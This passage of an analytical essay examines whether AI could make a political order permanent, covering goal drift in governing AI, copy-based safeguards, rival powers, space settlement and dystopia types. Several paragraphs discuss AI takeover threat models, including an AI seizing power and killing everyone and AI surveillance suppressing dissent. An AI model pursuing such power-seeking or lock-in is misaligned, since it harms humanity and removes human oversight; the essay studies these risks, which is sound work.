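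Caplan argues that a totalitarian regime lasts only if each generation of leaders still believes in it, and that potential leaders can lose that belief when they see that freer countries are richer and happier. He thinks this happened to the Soviet elite. A totalitarian world government wouldn't have this problem, because there would be no freer countries to compare it with. Caplan therefore warns that people who want a world government to prevent global catastrophes could bring about something worse.

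The Tokugawa shoguns, who neglected guns because they had nobody to fight, offer some support for this view. Their regime, which Djuve and colleagues date from 1615, lasted far longer than most and fell in 1868, only fifteen years after American warships arrived. That timing is consistent with isolation having kept the regime in power, but one case can't show that it did.

On Econlib in 2008, Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and then last for at least another thousand. This estimate is bolder than it may seem, because even if such a government were certain to arise, its yearly risk of ending could be no more than about 0.3%, roughly a seventh of the rate for monarchies. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* gives a rough estimate of below 1%. Neither figure is based on data about world governments, because there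 has never been one.

### Would the goals stay the same?

An AI system that governs has to keep learning, and what it learns could change its goals. Suppose its founders told it to enforce a ban on slavery, and two centuries later people can make digital copies of themselves. The founders never considered whether a person who puts their own copy to work owns a slave, so even a perfect record of their views might not settle the question. Two systems equally faithful to the founders could answer it differently.

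Finnveden and colleagues suggest several safeguards. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original, give each the facts in a different order, and let them argue and vote. Other copies could check the work of systems that had been running for a long time.

These safeguards would help more against random drift in one copy than against an argument that persuades every copy, because a thousand copies that make the same mistake are no better than one. The fresh copies would also need a long briefing before they could judge a world two centuries older than the one they knew, and whoever wrote the briefing could influence their judgment.

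As a last resort, the institution could ban troublesome ideas, or stop all progress in philosophy and technology. It would then have less need to learn, but would also be less able to handle anything new. It might have no way to leave the Earth before the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable in about a billion years, though a regime that only wanted to last a million years could accept that.

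Identical copies could also come into conflict with one another. MacAskill imagines that Stalin had copied his mind and filled the Politburo, the police and the army with Stalins. He thinks such a regime could last indefinitely if nobody outside interfered. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that human goals are partly selfish, so each copy of a person could want to put its own interests first. Stalin would be an especially bad person to copy, because he spent much of his career getting rid of colleagues who might replace him. Copies of an AI system would avoid this problem if their goal made no reference to the system itself, though nobody has shown how to build a system that keeps such a goal for centuries.

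### Could rivals or distance prevent it?

Several countries may have advanced AI at about the same time, with none able to conquer the others. People in a badly governed country would then still have somewhere to flee and someone to ask for help. Competition could also force every government to keep changing.

MacAskill replies that a world with several powers could become permanent too. If defence became much easier than attack, each government could hold its territory indefinitely and lock in its own system at home. Governments could also sign treaties and have AI enforce them. Each would need to check that the other side's police and military AI would really obey the treaty, which would require a far better understanding of how AI systems work than anyone has now.

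History gives some reason to doubt that defence would stay ahead of attack. Castles and trenches each protected defenders until attackers found a way past them. MacAskill answers that this cycle would end once there was nothing left to invent. If he is wrong, or if reaching that point takes several centuries, rivals would have many chances to overcome the defenders' advantage.

Distance would also make control harder to maintain. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years across, so a ruler at one end who sent an order to the other would wait about 200,000 years for a reply. Distant colonies would have to govern themselves. If there were a thousand of them, and each had a one in a million chance per year of abandoning the founders' goals, one would do so every thousand years on average.

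Finnveden and colleagues think that colonies could stay loyal without supervision if they all had the same well-protected goals and an agreed procedure for settling differences. A regime that didn't trust colonies to stay loyal could instead keep to a few neighbouring solar systems, or forbid anyone to leave the Earth. They think alien civilisations are the most likely thing to disrupt an order that was otherwise locked in, but they don't expect contact for billions of years.

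Settling space could make some arrangements harder to change. If a star system is easy to defend, whoever settles it first can keep it. MacAskill points out that an auction of star systems would then turn wealth held at the time of the auction into lasting power. Nobody would rule every system, but the original division might still be impossible to undo.

### What if the rulers change their minds?

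A regime can also end because its leaders decide to end it. Under a strict definition, an order isn't locked in as long as somebody can still change it. MacAskill thinks this definition leaves out some of the most important cases, in which rulers could change society but never do. He prefers the concept of "persistent path-dependence", where an event that could easily have gone another way affects the future for a large part of civilisation's lifetime. For example, it might matter for ever whether the United States or China dominated the world after AGI, even if the winner's system of government later changed a great deal.

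For people living under a bad regime, the difference between "cannot change" and "will not change" matters. If there is some chance each year that the ruler will decide to reform, the cumulative chance grows over time, as with any other risk, so permanence would require the yearly chance to keep falling also.

MacAskill suggests several ways that outcome could be made permanent. A dictator who controlled the world would never have to hear an opposing view. Rulers might alter their own minds so that they could no longer doubt their religion or party. They could also design the next generation, whether human or artificial, to agree with them. In that case, he argues, a world dictatorship wouldn't need secret police, because nobody would want to rebel.

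But a ruler who values power has a reason to keep the ability to change course. Finnveden and colleagues concede that perhaps almost nobody would build an institution whose goal its founders couldn't later change. Djuve and colleagues found that past rulers also reformed their regimes quite often. Many did so under pressure from crowds, creditors or rival states, though, and a ruler with loyal machines and no rivals would feel much less of that pressure.

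A locked-in order could also be designed to allow some change. Finnveden and colleagues suggest an institution that would resist all change except through democratic votes or moral reflection. It would always hold elections, and voters could use them to change its laws and leaders.

According to the EA Forum, the philosopher Toby Ord distinguishes three kinds of unrecoverable dystopia by how many of their inhabitants want them. In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In an undesired dystopia nobody wants it, and in a desired dystopia most people do.

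A dystopia that nobody wants can last if people expect each other to enforce it. The blogger Scott Alexander imagined a society with two rules: everyone must give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day, and everyone must unite to kill anyone who breaks either rule. Everyone hates the system, but anyone who stops will be killed. Such a society could collapse in a day if people found a safe way to tell one another what they thought, but AI that monitored every conversation could prevent this.

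A desired dystopia is the hardest kind to escape, because nobody tries to, and also the hardest to identify. One example on the EA Forum is a rich and busy world in which machines have replaced every conscious being, so nobody is left to enjoy it. Whether that world is a dystopia depends on what one thinks makes life good. *Democratising Risk* objects that when researchers define such risks by lost value, they tie their field to one group's values. That is a fair objection to calling such a world a dystopia, but it doesn't affect whether people could escape it.

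### Why extinction is different

Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, counts human extinction as another way for humanity to become locked into a bad future. It differs from all the dystopias because no police force, stored goal or treaty has to keep working to maintain it, so the calculation about yearly risk doesn't apply. (Machines might some day recreate people from stored records, but they would have to want to.)

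Human extinction would be permanent, but it might not end intelligent life. MacAskill thinks another species would more likely than not develop civilisation if humans died out and most other mammals survived. He also gives about even odds that aliens would eventually settle this part of the universe if no new civilisation arose on Earth. These are guesses, but together they imply less than a one in four chance that this part of the universe would stay empty. If AI had killed everyone, its own civilisation would probably continue.

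An AI wouldn't need to be able to run a permanent government to cause a permanent disaster. If it took power and killed everyone, humans would stay extinct even if the AI broke down a year later.

### How an order that defends itself differs from a road

The technologies that earlier societies got stuck with did nothing to prevent their own removal. A road can't stop a city from tearing it up, and in Brian Arthur's model of two competing technologies, a government could always restore the weaker one by paying enough adopters to choose it.

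Now suppose the stronger technology had an owner who matched every government payment. As long as the owner had more money, the government could never close the gap by paying. The owner could also buy up the rival's suppliers, or have the officials behind the scheme arrested. How hard it was to switch would no longer depend only on how many people used the technology, because the owner would make switching harder whenever somebody tried to bring it about.

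The defender of a political order can also ban inventions that might free people from it, the way computers freed typists from a fixed keyboard layout. So although people eventually escaped from older technologies, this is weak evidence that they could escape from a government run by AI. The fact that people get stuck with keyboards and roads is equally weak evidence that they couldn't.

Past dictators also defended themselves, but only with other people's help. A defender that didn't need such help would still have weaknesses that roads and keyboards lack. It could misjudge a threat, and people might persuade it or bargain with it. Finnveden and colleagues say their main uncertainty about threats of mass destruction is computer security, because a single hack might do worldwide damage where power is very centralised. Thousands of identical copies protect an institution against fires and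 earthquakes, but if one copy has a flaw that a hacker can use, they all do.
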